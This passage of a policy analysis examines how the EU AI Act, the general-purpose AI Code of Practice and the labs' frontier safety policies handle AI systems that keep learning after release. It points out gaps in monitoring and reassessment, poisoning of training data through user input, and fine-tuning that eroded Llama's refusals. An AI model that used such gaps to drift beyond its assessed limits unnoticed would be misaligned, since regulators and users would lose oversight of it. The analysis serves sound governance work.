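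If a system continues to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not treat changes to the system and its performance as a substantial modification, provided that the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed these changes, so it can't simply declare that the system may change in any way. CERRE reads the rule as covering learning from users or from the surroundings, as long as the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

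As written, this rule handles gradual change well. The definition does not mention versions, and changes are measured against the first assessment, not the previous update. A hundred harmless-looking updates that together take a system past its assessed limits would therefore require a new assessment. But nothing in Article 43 requires anyone to check the system at the point when it crosses a limit, and the provider may not notice.

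The limits may also be generous. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including education and employment, providers assess their own products without an outside body. A company that wants its product to keep learning therefore decides how far the product may change and confirms that this is acceptable. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a change plan before the maker can use it.

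It can be hard to tell whether even ordinary retraining counts as a "substantial modification". CERRE imagines a retailer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the software's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper. These companies have an interest in how broadly the term applies, although the paper's author takes full responsibility for its content and conclusions.

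In a second example, one hospital system estimates patients' risk before an operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a change plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives scores with a different meaning from those its maker tested it on, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The risk to patients may therefore have changed even if neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

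### Feedback loops and monitoring

Under *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. For example, recruitment software that learns from the performance of people the company hired gets no performance data on the applicants it rejected. If it mistakenly gives one group low scores, that group is left out of the data that could have corrected the mistake. The developer might respond by sending some low-scoring applicants to human recruiters and having the software learn from the results.

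The duty addresses a cause of gradual change, so it applies whether or not the provider names a new version. But it doesn't cover drift that occurs because a system's users change or because each update weakens something learned earlier. Other parts of the article help with these cases by requiring providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and requiring the system to perform consistently throughout its life. The stated accuracy can serve as a fixed standard, like the 90% floor in the brain-scan example, although an overall figure may not show a decline for one group of people.

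Article 15 also requires protection, where appropriate, against attackers who tamper with training data. This matters more for a system that learns from its users, since anyone who can use it may be able to influence its training. Article 15 does not specify how much resilience is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and possible difficulties applying them. More practical advice is starting to appear. A guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a section on how systems that continue to learn can degrade and how to limit the damage.

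*Article 72* is the provision best suited to gradual change. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. This duty applies even without an update or new version. Where relevant, providers must also analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems, which should cover cases like the hospital alarm. *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

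Article 72 requires only that providers monitor their systems in proportion to the technology and its risks, under a plan they write themselves. It doesn't specify how often they must check or how large a decline should worry them. A provider that reviewed a few averages once a year might therefore conclude that nothing was wrong, despite slow drift that a more careful plan would have revealed early. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces and other law-enforcement users, so monitoring can miss problems that appear only in that data.

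### Dates and older systems

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk classification and Article 15, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
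| The same rules, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Articles 43 and 72 of the Act are not postponed, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed. The two articles therefore have little to apply to until those rules take effect. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The template will be voluntary, so providers will have more freedom to fit monitoring to their products, but weak plans will be harder to rule out.

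By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as certain parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, and it may limit those parts accordingly. For medical devices, the duty to control feedback loops could then depend on whether device law contains an equivalent duty.

The Act leaves a larger gap for older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only after "significant changes" in its design. A company that first sells recruitment software in November 2027, and whose software learns every day, could argue that the design includes the update rule, which has stayed the same, so learning does not change the design. A regulator could reply that the software no longer works as it did. Under the amending regulation, older systems keep their exemption while their design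 "remains unchanged", but the regulation does not specify whether new weights count as a change of design. On the company's reading, the software could keep changing indefinitely without coming under the high-risk rules, unless it was intended for public authorities.

### General-purpose models

Composer writes code, which is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so its updates would not normally need an assessment under Article 43. More generally, CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to measure a modification against.

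The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, partly fills this gap for the most capable models. Companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks and why they consider those risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

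The six-month rule can catch gradual change because it depends on the calendar. But a system updated every five hours would go through about 876 updates between reports. The code also calls for lighter tests at points the company chooses in advance, based on time, the amount of computation used in training, or other measures. Those choices will largely determine how soon anyone notices drift.

A different threshold applies when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the company making the change takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training a small adapter takes far less computation than that, even if it greatly changes the model's behaviour.

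The leading laboratories have also set triggers in their own voluntary policies, which mainly concern dangerous capabilities:

- Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.
- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A version from February 2026 added public risk reports every three to six months.
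- OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The version of April 2025 relies on judgement instead. It covers new frontier models, incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and changes in deployment that make earlier reports inapplicable.

Anthropic's 2024 rule compared a model with the last one that had a full assessment, so small changes could add up and trigger a new assessment. Compute alone would still have been a poor guide to when one was needed. If each update used 0.01% of the computation of the original training and nothing else improved, a model updated every five hours would take about 17 years to reach the fourfold threshold. The six-month limit on accumulated fine-tuning would have triggered an assessment much sooner.

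OpenAI's newer rule has no such limit for incremental updates. Someone must first notice an unexpected gain in capability, which is difficult if the gain is spread over hundreds of checkpoints. Triggers based on capability can also miss a loss of safety. In the fine-tuning experiments, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose severalfold after three harmless tasks, a tiny amount of training compared with its original training.
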